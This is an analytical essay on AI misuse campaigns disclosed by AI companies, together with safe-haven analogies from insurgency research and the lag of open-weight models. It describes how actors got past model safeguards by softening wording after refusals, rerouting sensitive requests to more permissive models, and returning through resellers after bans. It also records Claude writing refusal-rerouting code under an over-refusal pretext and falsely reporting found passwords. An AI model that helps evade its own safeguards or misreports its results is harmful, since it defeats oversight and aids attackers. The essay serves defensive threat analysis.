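Expert testers stop once they have beaten a safeguard. Evidence of what happens after that comes mostly from the campaigns that AI companies caught and chose to describe. In most of these cases the actor got useful help from a model, and in many the actor did real damage. It is harder to tell whether the actor got what it wanted, and often the company doesn't know either.

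### Fifteen campaigns

The table covers hacking, fraud, weapons and surveillance. Influence operations are covered later because they need a different measure. The table leaves out illicit distillation because the volume of data taken matters more than any single outcome.

Most of the cases come from Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the extortionist, the intruder in Vietnam and the two North Korean groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the romance scam and the fake consulting firm. Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign in November 2025. The GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for groups that misuse AI.

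| Actor | Time observed | Targets or project | Known result | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) | 1 month | 42 political and media organizations and their suppliers | Entered at least 14 and published personal data | Goal, probably |
| Russian-linked spies (GTG-20006) | Not given | More than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Stole mail from at least 8 organizations, and drone technology | Goal, in part |
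| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) | Not given | Any exposed company | Stole data from thousands of organizations | Effect |
| Russian-speaking criminals (GTG-50020) | About 4 days | About 30 AI companies | Stole API keys but never reached the unreleased model | Effect |
| Chinese state-sponsored group (GTG-1002) | Not given | About 30 organizations | Broke into a handful | Effect |
| Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha (GTG-10007) | Not given | About 50 organizations | Got into at least 3 | Effect |
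| Extortionist (GTG-2002) | 1 month | At least 17 organizations | Stole data and demanded ransoms | Effect |
| Chinese intruder in Vietnam | 9 months | Telecom, government and farming systems | Apparently broke into several | Effect |
| North Korean malware distributors | 1 day | Software developers | Lost or abandoned their accounts before sending a prompt | None |
| North Korean remote workers | Not given | Technology companies | Got and kept jobs | Goal |
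| Weapons cell in Yemen (GTG-87001) | Not given | A guided rocket and two missile programs | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success | Assistance |
| Freelance drone developers in Russia (GTG-27005) | From May 2026 | A swarm of attack drones | Tested software in simulation and on circuit boards | Assistance |
| Consultant in Mali (GTG-50027) | Not given | About 25 million SIM cards | Built a surveillance platform that went into use | Goal |
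| Romance scammers in Cambodia | Not given | Men in Indonesia | Probably defrauded hundreds of people a month | Goal, probably |
| Fake consulting firm, probably in China | Not given | US officials and analysts | Drafted emails, with no known replies | Assistance |

The last column gives the highest level that the published evidence supports, though other analysts could score some rows differently. An espionage campaign counts as reaching its goal only if the spies clearly got the kind of material they were looking for. Counting any data theft by spies would move the GTG-1002, Changsha and Vietnam campaigns from effect to goal, raising the number of campaigns that reached their goals from five to eight. The observed times are minimums because a company can watch an actor only while the actor uses its model.

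### Break-ins

In the spring of 2026, a single French speaker used Claude to attack European political parties, think tanks, media outlets and the software companies that serve them. The campaign ran for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic found that the actor had gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. One political campaign platform lost about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. The actor then set up dark-web services where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name. If the aim was to expose political opponents, the campaign succeeded, and banning the actor could not undo the exposure.

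Figures like 14 out of 42 are rare, but two other campaigns allow a rough comparison. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that GTG-1002, a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did most of the hands-on work, but the group broke into only a handful of its targets. Claude sometimes made the work harder by claiming to have found passwords that turned out not to work.

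The operators in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates, targeted about fifty organizations. Anthropic describes three successes, against an education company, a retailer and a Southeast Asian government agency. If there were no others, the success rate per target was about 6 percent, compared with 33 percent for the hacktivist and perhaps 10 to 15 percent for GTG-1002.

These differences probably have more to do with how targets were counted than with the actors' skill. A "target" can be an organization that the actor attacked for days or one that it scanned only once.

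The Russian espionage case shows how easily successes can be miscounted. Anthropic links the actor, GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds operation. It found more than 20 organizations in the actor's planning, reconnaissance and live operations. CyberScoop reported in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organizations, which sounds like a 100 percent success rate. Anthropic confirms less than that. The actor's main email operation took mail records from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. Even eight out of 20 would be a doubtful rate, because the actor also scanned the systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organizations, and it is unclear how much the two sets of organizations overlap.

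Still, these spies got some of what they wanted. They were especially interested in military drones, and they copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components. They stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, which revealed details of an unannounced product. They also took more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Nobody has shown publicly what the Russian state did with any of it.

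ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. Anthropic found several groups of its suspected affiliates using Claude. One group broke into a business software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A similar breach exposed thousands of organizations. The affiliates also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted some of the stolen data on a public website to pressure the company to pay.

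Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid. In 2025 it also didn't say whether anyone paid the extortionist who demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 from each victim. Coveware's figures from ordinary extortion suggest that some victims probably did. If 15 percent of companies pay when attackers steal data without encrypting it, and a gang extorts ten companies that decide independently, there is an 80 percent chance that at least one pays. The only income on record is the $2,000 and $5,000 that one ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected as rewards for reporting security flaws to two companies it had also broken into and extorted.

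GTG-50020 is the only hacking group in the table that definitely missed its stated goal. Before turning to the AI industry, it had stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The group then tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. It could steal valuable data from somebody but could not get the specific thing it wanted, which fits the earlier arithmetic about attackers with a single target. This is only one case, though, and the target was a company that knows a great deal about its own model.

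### Fraud and false employment

The clearest successes in the table are the North Korean remote workers, whose salaries help pay for their country's weapons programs. Anthropic found that about 80 percent of their Claude use was consistent with already having a job, and that they seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. This is strong evidence both that they succeeded and that Claude made them more capable. The FBI estimates that the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but nobody has worked out how much of that depends on AI.

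The romance scammers in Cambodia probably reached their goal too. They ran a fake dating service that pressed Indonesian men into making a series of payments for invented tasks and fees. OpenAI found daily reports in which the scammers estimated how much they could finally extract from each target. Their messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day.

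OpenAI could not verify those claims, and scam workers may exaggerate to please their supervisors. In another Cambodian case, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier frauds. The FBI had issued a public warning in that case, which confirms that the scam was real but doesn't show how much it earned.

The profits of a large fraud can also be unknown. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps where about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy credits to keep talking, so the studio must have earned something, but Anthropic does not report how much.

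### Weapons that haven't worked yet

The cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests, and the cell got far enough to test-fire a guided rocket. Within hours, the cell asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong.

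Anthropic has no evidence that the cell has fielded a working weapon. The table therefore rates the case only as assistance, even though a launch is a real-world event. It would be a mistake to treat the case as closed, because rocket programs often fail several tests before one succeeds, and this cell had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

As far as outsiders can tell, three other weapons projects stopped before they produced a weapon. The Russian freelancers wanted drones that could select and attack people without human approval, and they had loaded code onto real circuit boards. An actor in China produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. A second actor in China developed 12 versions of a program for choosing which air defenses to suppress first, and at one point changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic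 could see the software and documents but very little of what the actors did with them.

The surveillance platform in Mali got much further. A consultant used Claude to build it so that the country's intelligence service could monitor all three national mobile networks. It can produce a file on any phone number without a court order. The platform runs on local computers with local AI models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the engineering work but not the surveillance.

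### The reach of influence operations

Anthropic and OpenAI rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. It measures how far a message travels from the accounts that first posted it. The last two columns show how many operations each company put in each category in 2026.

| Category | What it means | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
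| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | 1 | 1 |
| Two | It appears on several platforms, or spreads to several communities on one | 3 | 0 |
| Three | It spreads to several communities on several platforms | 3 | 1 |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | 1 | 2 |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | 0 | 0 |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | 0 | 0 |

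Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations it described in September. OpenAI rated four of the six operations in its February and June reports. Neither company rated any of these twelve above Category Four.

The number of articles an operation publishes has little to do with its rating. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Each site had its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. Few real people seem to have noticed, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

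The operation in the Central African Republic was Category Four, although it relied on one Claude account run by a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui. The user wrote scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts daily on 98.9 FM. According to the research project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, created and funded the station in 2017. The operation also got airtime for its material on the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training course for journalists. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, but the rest of the work continued.

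The obvious explanation is that the Russian operation already had listeners. Its radio station had been building an audience for years, while Anthropic caught the French network early.

OpenAI reported that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. An operator can use an AI model to write thousands of posts in an afternoon, but still has to find, buy or build an audience.

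### What the Breakout Scale misses

A high category doesn't necessarily mean a large audience. OpenAI placed the Rybar operation at the top of Category Three, despite the tweet with 150,000 views, because it found no mainstream outlet repeating the content. It gave a low Category Four to a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The campaign's typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions, but it rated higher because regional news sites had published some of its articles. A Russian operation in Africa got the same rating after news sites ran commentary attributed to "Dr Manuel Godsin", an apparently fictitious academic.

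The ratings also depend on what investigators can confirm. Anthropic put an operation it traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates in Category Three, and said a higher rating would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy. The operation also wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. In its overview of trends, Anthropic describes ghost-written testimony as "delivered" in a live session, but in the case study it says it cannot confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience. If diplomats heard the speeches and changed their minds, the true category would be higher, but an AI company would have great difficulty finding that out.

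Above all, the scale measures exposure, not persuasion. The best evidence on persuasion predates current AI models. During the 2016 US election, a Russian company called the Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Mainstream news outlets quoted some of them, which would put the campaign in at least Category Four. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election* (Eady et al., 2023) compared repeated survey answers from about 1,500 Americans with what had appeared in their Twitter feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of those who saw a lot of the material were already strong Republicans. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

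That study covers one platform and one election, and it could have missed small effects or effects on people who never saw the tweets. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a high Breakout category as evidence that an operation reached its goal.

Some operations may not need to persuade anyone. LKM Company appears to have worked for paying customers, so it could achieve its goal of earning a fee even if nobody read the articles. Other operations aim to silence people. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose reports described a large effort to harass government critics. One report recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3 percent) got over 300 shares or comments. That is a failure if judged by its effect on public opinion, but according to the reports, some dissidents had become less active or given up. OpenAI could not confirm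 this, but thinks the claims should be taken seriously.

### Why the table is not a base rate

Eleven of the fifteen campaigns in the first table, or 73 percent, reached at least the level of effect. That share is not a new campaign's chance of doing the same, because the companies picked these cases as notable. The table is also weighted toward cases with a known result, which are easier to score.

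The true success rate depends on how likely campaigns that reach effect are to appear in published reports, compared with those that stop earlier. The odds in the table are 11 to 4. If campaigns that reach effect are ten times as likely to appear, the true odds are 11 to 40, a success rate of 22 percent. If they are a hundred times as likely to appear, the true rate is under 3 percent. If they are only half as likely to appear, because they are harder to detect, the true rate is 85 percent. No company has published the data needed to choose between these figures.

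Companies sometimes have a reason to publish failed campaigns too. Anthropic presented the case of the North Korean malware distributors as proof that its automatic detection works. It banned two of their four accounts on the day the accounts were created, and the distributors gave up on the other two. But outside researchers found that the wider campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims. Anthropic recorded the case as a complete success for the defense, though it was probably only a minor inconvenience to the North Koreans.

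An AI company can't see what happens outside its service. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly that campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back. The campaign did badly, and none of the videos OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views.

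Google's January 2025 study of how government-backed hackers used Gemini described their activity by country and stage of attack, but didn't follow individual campaigns through to their victims. It found that Gemini made the hackers more productive without giving them novel capabilities.

A campaign also enters the record only if someone notices it. Anthropic found the radio operation through a tip from the researchers already investigating Wagner, and a pro-government campaign in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI's investigation of the fictitious Dr Godsin began with a lead from Meta. Operations that leave traces in several places are more likely to be found this way than those that leave few.

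A ban doesn't show how a campaign ended. The operator of a platform for biology researchers, for example, returned within days of being banned. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is larger than any set of case studies, but like them, it covers only accounts the company caught.

A provider could produce a much better estimate by publishing, without naming anybody, the highest level reached by each campaign it banned in, say, three months. The estimate would still leave out undetected campaigns, but it would remove the largest source of bias, which is the selection of campaigns that seem worth writing about.

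### Where campaigns get stuck

The table is more useful for comparing kinds of campaign than for estimating an overall success rate. All eight hacking campaigns that got to use Claude broke into someone's systems, while none of the weapons projects is known to have produced a working weapon. Part of this gap comes from selection, because a company would probably disclose a missile program at any stage but might not report a hacker who never broke in.

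The gap also has a practical cause. When an AI agent runs commands on a victim's network, its output is already part of the attack, so little more has to happen before it does harm. In one ShinyHunters breach, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Guidance software is only one component of a rocket, and someone still has to build the rocket, launch it and diagnose any misses. The Malian platform was also software, but its customer was a state that could use it on the country's phone networks.

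Refusals often blocked individual requests but didn't end the campaign. In a Chinese operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria, Claude refused a contractor's most serious requests, including help with covert interrogation, but still translated messages and advised on conversations with potential recruits. Claude also refused at several points to help a Turkish company build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, but the company continued with milder wording. These refusals may have made the campaigns less harmful. We can't tell how many other actors gave up after a refusal, because case studies rarely cover people who quit early.

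Once a campaign has had some effect, its outcome depends mostly on who else has to cooperate, as in ordinary hacking. Influence operations need strangers to read, believe and act on what they post. Almost all the influence operations that either company described in 2026 published something, but none is known to have changed a vote or a government's policy.

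## How much does a safe haven help?

A safe haven, or sanctuary, is a place or channel where an attacker can work beyond the defender's reach. Some actors already had one when AI companies banned them. The Malian surveillance platform, for instance, ran on local models and kept working after its builder lost access to Claude. Rebels have used havens for much longer, and researchers have counted how often those with one won.

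### Sanctuary and sponsorship in 89 wars

For its 2010 study of 89 insurgencies, RAND recorded whether the rebels could retreat to a neighboring country and whether that country sheltered them willingly. A government counted as willing even if it only tolerated the rebels, and as unwilling if it didn't want them but couldn't stop them. RAND also recorded whether a foreign state supported the insurgents and whether that support ended.

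| Insurgents' situation | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed | Ongoing | Insurgents' share of clear wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing host | 20 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 63% |
| Unwilling host | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| No sanctuary | 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 19% |
| State support that lasted | 19 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 86% |
| State support that ended | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 20% |
| Support from non-state groups only | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 44% |
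| No outside support | 1 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 8% |

The three sanctuary rows together cover all 89 wars, as do the four support rows. The counts come from RAND's tables, which differ slightly from its text in places. Insurgents who had a state sponsor at any point won 21 wars and lost 11. Those whose sponsor withdrew won 2 and lost 8.

RAND concluded that sanctuary improves the odds only when the host provides it voluntarily, because insurgents with an unwilling host did no better than average. But that average includes the 46 insurgencies with willing hosts, which raise it. Insurgents with unwilling hosts won 3 of their 10 finished wars, compared with 3 of 21 for those with no sanctuary. Ten wars are too few to show whether an unwilling host helps almost as much as a willing one or hardly at all.

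Five of the 14 insurgencies with unwilling hosts also had no outside support, and three more had only a little. RAND therefore suggests that sanctuary may matter less as a safe place than as a sign of broader help from the host. Multiplying the advantage of sanctuary by the advantage of sponsorship would probably count much of the same help twice.

A safe haven is still useful in itself, because rebels can rest, train and reorganize there after a defeat. US and allied Afghan forces shattered the Taliban's army in 2001, and the survivors fell back to Pakistan. By 2006 they had recovered enough to seize several districts in southern Afghanistan. In the race formula, a safe haven raises the chance of getting back in after an expulsion.

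A haven can be inside the country where a group is fighting. In Iraq, al-Qaeda's local branch used the city of Fallujah, which US forces could not enter in the summer of 2004, and later the deserts and farmland of Anbar province. RAND linked the group's defeat in Anbar much more closely to the loss of these internal refuges than to its sanctuary in Syria. The fighters already had plenty of weapons and military training, so they mainly needed somewhere to plan, rest and build bombs.

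### Do sponsors simply back winners?

RAND warns that its findings are "correlative and not necessarily causative". Foreign governments may prefer rebels who look likely to win and abandon those who look likely to lose.

The figures for withdrawn support are especially open to this explanation. Suppose sponsors had no effect on the 32 sponsored wars with a clear winner, and 21 insurgencies would have won and 11 lost anyway. If sponsors abandoned 8 of the 11 losers but only 2 of the 21 winners, insurgencies with lasting support would have won 19 wars and lost 3, while those whose support was withdrawn would have won 2 and lost 8, exactly as in the table. Sponsors also have less time to withdraw when an insurgency wins quickly.

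The overall record of 21 wins and 11 losses avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on whether the support ended. It could still reflect sponsors choosing likely winners when they began their support. States backed 21 of the 26 insurgencies that won (81 percent) and 11 of the 28 that lost (39 percent). If their support had no effect, sponsors must have backed eventual winners at twice the rate of eventual losers, which seems possible if they waited to see who survived the first few years.

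But sponsors often choose badly, or for reasons that have little to do with the rebels' chances. RAND notes that China tended to back losing causes in Africa, including insurgencies in Angola, Mozambique and Namibia. China later shifted some of its support to groups the Soviet Union already backed, which looks more like choosing groups likely to win. Saudi Arabia stayed out of North Yemen's civil war for six months, until Egyptian aircraft struck across the Saudi border. It then gave the royalist rebels money and political support, and within about six months they had fought a much stronger Egyptian force to a standstill.

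Greece comes closest to a natural experiment. Communist insurgents there depended on bases and supplies in Yugoslavia, whose leader, Tito, closed the border in July 1949 because the Greek Communist party had sided with Moscow in his quarrel with the Soviet Union, not because the rebels were losing. The war ended that year. However, the Greek army had nearly doubled in size and had a capable new commander, and the rebels were already on the defensive by early summer. RAND considers the loss of Yugoslavia essential to their collapse, but they might still have lost, only later, if the border had stayed open.

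Sponsors therefore probably do help, though by less than the raw ratios suggest.

### Criminals whom no one will extradite

Many countries, including France, refuse to extradite their own citizens but can prosecute them at home for crimes committed abroad. A government creates a haven for hackers when it neither extradites nor prosecutes them. Russia, whose constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, is the best-known example. Chainalysis estimated that about 74 percent of ransomware revenue in 2021 went to groups probably linked to Russia. The haven may not be the main reason, because Russia also has many skilled programmers.

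Police rarely catch hackers even outside havens. Third Way, a US think tank, estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) that US authorities took enforcement action in about 3 of every 1,000 reported cyber incidents. Including unreported incidents would lower that rate. By comparison, US police cleared about 46 percent of violent crimes and 18 percent of property crimes.

That rate is per incident, and one hacker can cause hundreds. If each incident carried an independent 0.3 percent risk, someone responsible for 500 of them would have a 78 percent chance of facing action over at least one. In a haven, the same government blocks every case, so the risks are not independent, and a criminal who stays there can commit many more crimes at little extra risk.

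A safe haven usually protects criminals only while they stay there. Roman Seleznev, a Russian who sold stolen card numbers, traveled to the Maldives in 2014, where US agents took him into custody. A US court later sentenced him to 27 years in prison. Maksim Yakubets, whom US prosecutors charged in 2019 with leading the hacking group Evil Corp, stayed in Russia and remained free for years despite a $5 million reward.

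A host can also change its mind for its own reasons, as Tito did. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested alleged members of the ransomware gang REvil after a request from the United States. Cooperation broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

There seem to be no public figures comparing the success rates of gangs in havens with those of similar gangs elsewhere. The evidence supports the claim that havens let criminals keep operating, but it doesn't show how much havens improve any one campaign's chance of success.

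### What counts as a haven for AI misuse?

Someone misusing an AI system needs to keep getting answers without anyone refusing the requests, linking them to each other or acting on them. Several channels can offer some of this protection.

| Haven | Who can see the requests | What the original provider's ban takes away |
|---|---|---|
| A country that won't act against the user | The provider | The account, but not the user's freedom |
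| A reseller that hides its customers | The provider, without knowing who sent them | The reseller's accounts, and with them many customers' access |
| A service that retains no data | The provider, but only while it handles them | The account, if anyone notices the misuse |
| A rival model with weaker safeguards | The rival company | Nothing |
| An open-weight model run privately | Only the user | Nothing |

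An actor can combine several of these. For example, someone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve may reach Claude through a reseller and use another model for requests that Claude refuses.

Resellers make it harder to tell where one campaign ends and another begins. Anthropic investigated an account and found that it served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The classifiers did not block the work. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, but it could also help someone preserve or strengthen one. A worrying pattern in one person's requests is harder to see when they are mixed with a dozen other people's. But banning the account cuts off everyone who depends on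 it.

Havens can be dangerous for the people who use them. One group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Other resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI laboratories.

A rival model can also be less private than it looks. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days without telling the customers. One customer, who Anthropic believes probably had links to the Chinese military, thought they were using Kimi to analyze surveillance footage of a single person, but their requests ended up in the logs of an American company.

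Most people in these channels are probably not running misuse campaigns. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Ordinary users create steady demand for resellers, and a misuse campaign can hide among the other customers.

### The platform that came back

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism so that it gains or improves some ability. The proposed work aimed to change how easily the chikungunya virus spreads and how well it evades the immune system. Mosquitoes carry chikungunya, which can cause weeks of severe pain and fever and has no licensed treatment.

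Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that civilians would do the research, but the work was planned for a military research institute. That combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange related to the request.

The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, and they worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that retained no data, so Anthropic could not review what the scientists had asked. The platform's developers used Claude through resellers and fake accounts to build it. They also added a fallback that sent sensitive requests to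 a competitor's model if Claude was likely to refuse them.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it linked to the platform. It worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days, and within weeks development was continuing from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists still reached Claude through partner services that retained no data.

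The platform's developers then made Claude's refusals matter less by sending biology requests to more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if a request Claude would normally reject reached Claude at all. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers presented it as a fix for a model that refused too many harmless questions. Claude also helped edit the chikungunya project's research documents, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. Anthropic inferred from the documents that the project had moved beyond a funding proposal.

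In terms of the five levels, the platform regained access and got useful help with software and editing, but it is unknown whether it achieved anything at the level of effect. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it has not published what the other models told them, so it would be wrong to count this as a successful biological weapons campaign.

The case is fairly clear evidence about havens, though. The ban delayed the operator by a few days. The classifiers had a larger effect because they pushed the most sensitive requests away from Claude, but Anthropic could then no longer see those requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to downloadable models, argues that closing off open weights alone likewise moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

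Sometimes the models that a blocked user can still use are much weaker. Another researcher, also outside the countries Anthropic serves, spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of research on its stronger models, so all of the exchanges took place on its weakest ones, which served as a safe haven within Anthropic's own service. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design.

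### How far behind are open-weight models?

An actor who has lost access to every hosted service is usually left with open-weight models. The best of these trail the best closed models, and how far behind they are affects how much a ban can achieve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability index. In May 2026, it found that leading open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

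For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months in July 2026. The table also includes three results from other dates, taken from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings on the subject.

| Measured by | Capability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
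| AISI, through most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The two institutions use different tests, so the October figure may not mean that the hacking lag has grown again, but it does suggest that the lag isn't shrinking steadily toward zero. When AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, it set a new record for open-weight models but was still far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model's safeguards did not block the hacking tasks.

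The true lag may be longer than public tests suggest, because developers can tune a model to do well on tests that everyone knows. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag would then be nearly eight months. The post also cautions that private tests may overstate the lag, because some outside companies may run open models badly.

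### What the lag means for a ban

Suppose that a closed model offers a new capability in January, and an open-weight model matches it in July. If the provider bans an actor in January, the actor loses the capability for at most six months, plus the time needed to set up the open model. A ban in May leaves two months plus the setup. From July onward, a ban costs the actor only the setup time. If L is the lag, b is the time between the closed model's release and the ban, and s is the setup time, the longest delay is

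max(0, L − b) + s

This is a maximum because the actor may have a quicker route. The virology platform's operator returned to Claude within days, so the lag of open models hardly mattered. The formula also assumes that the open model is as good at the particular task and that the actor can run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of withholding open-weight releases, warns that the lag between releases, the time an actor needs to switch and the time until an attack are different quantities. For example, a gang may have a suitable model in July but not find a victim until December.

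Money affects the delay too. The best open-weight models need powerful computers, which a well-funded group can buy or rent. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best closed models within a year. An amateur who wants to keep everything on one home computer may therefore face a lag of up to a year, rather than four months.

Some campaigns need a capability that stays useful, such as writing convincing scam messages in another language. Open models can already do this, so a ban delays these campaigns by little more than the time it takes to set one up. Other campaigns have to keep up with defenders who use the newest models. A lasting ban could keep these actors permanently behind, because even if open models match today's best in six months, defenders will be using newer ones by then.

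An actor that is behind can still do harm, however. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A shorter lag also gives defenders less time to prepare, a concern AISI raised in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

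Companies can still make open models harder to get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that removing a model from hosting sites creates a significant barrier for many casual misusers. But a determined group can keep its own copy or get one from someone else. The original developer can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone install it.

### Where the comparison with territory fails

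RAND's record of 1 to 4 for insurgents who lost their sponsor has little bearing on open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded the way Tito could close a border. The record may be more relevant to resellers and services that retain no data, since the companies they depend on can cut them off. Even then, an actor can often find another reseller far more easily than a rebel army can find another neighboring country.

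Fighters also have to leave their sanctuary to attack, which gives the defender a chance to stop them at the border. A hacker can use a private model and attack a foreign company without leaving home. Someone who wants to build a weapon has less protection, because a private model can't hide a laboratory, a delivery of chemicals or a rocket test from the local police. The police are not much of an obstacle, though, if the weapon is for the local government.

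Willing hosts often gave rebels weapons, money and training as well as shelter. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't support any particular campaign, and a reseller will usually serve anyone who pays. If much of the advantage RAND measured came from active sponsorship, an anonymous account or a downloaded model should help less than the 63 percent figure for willing hosts suggests.

A banned AI user loses only a tool, whereas an army that loses its last refuge may cease to exist. As an invented example, suppose a fraud ring would succeed 20 percent of the time without AI, 27 percent with an open-weight model and 30 percent with the best closed model. A perfect ban from the closed model would lower the ring's chance of success by 10 points if it had no other model, but by only 3 if it had the open model as a haven.

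## What advantages do defenders have, and do they last?

A company that hosts its own AI model controls the tool that a misuse campaign depends on. It can monitor how the people running the campaign use the model, change safeguards for every user at once, ban accounts, withhold its strongest models and warn other companies. How long each advantage lasts depends mostly on how quickly they can adapt or switch to another tool.

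### What the host can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI laboratories that covertly collected Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic learned more about these laboratories during the attacks than most victims of ordinary hacking learn about their attackers in that time. It detected MiniMax while the laboratory was still collecting answers, before it released the model it was training. Anthropic also traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

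Most of the evidence of distillation is in the pattern of requests. A single prompt that asks Claude to act as a careful data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation. An actor can make the pattern harder to detect by spreading requests across more accounts. In one ten-day period, according to Anthropic, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six per account per day, and many ordinary customers would send more. Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, ran about 770,000 exchanges through 273 accounts in ten days, or roughly 280 per account per day, which should be much easier to detect.

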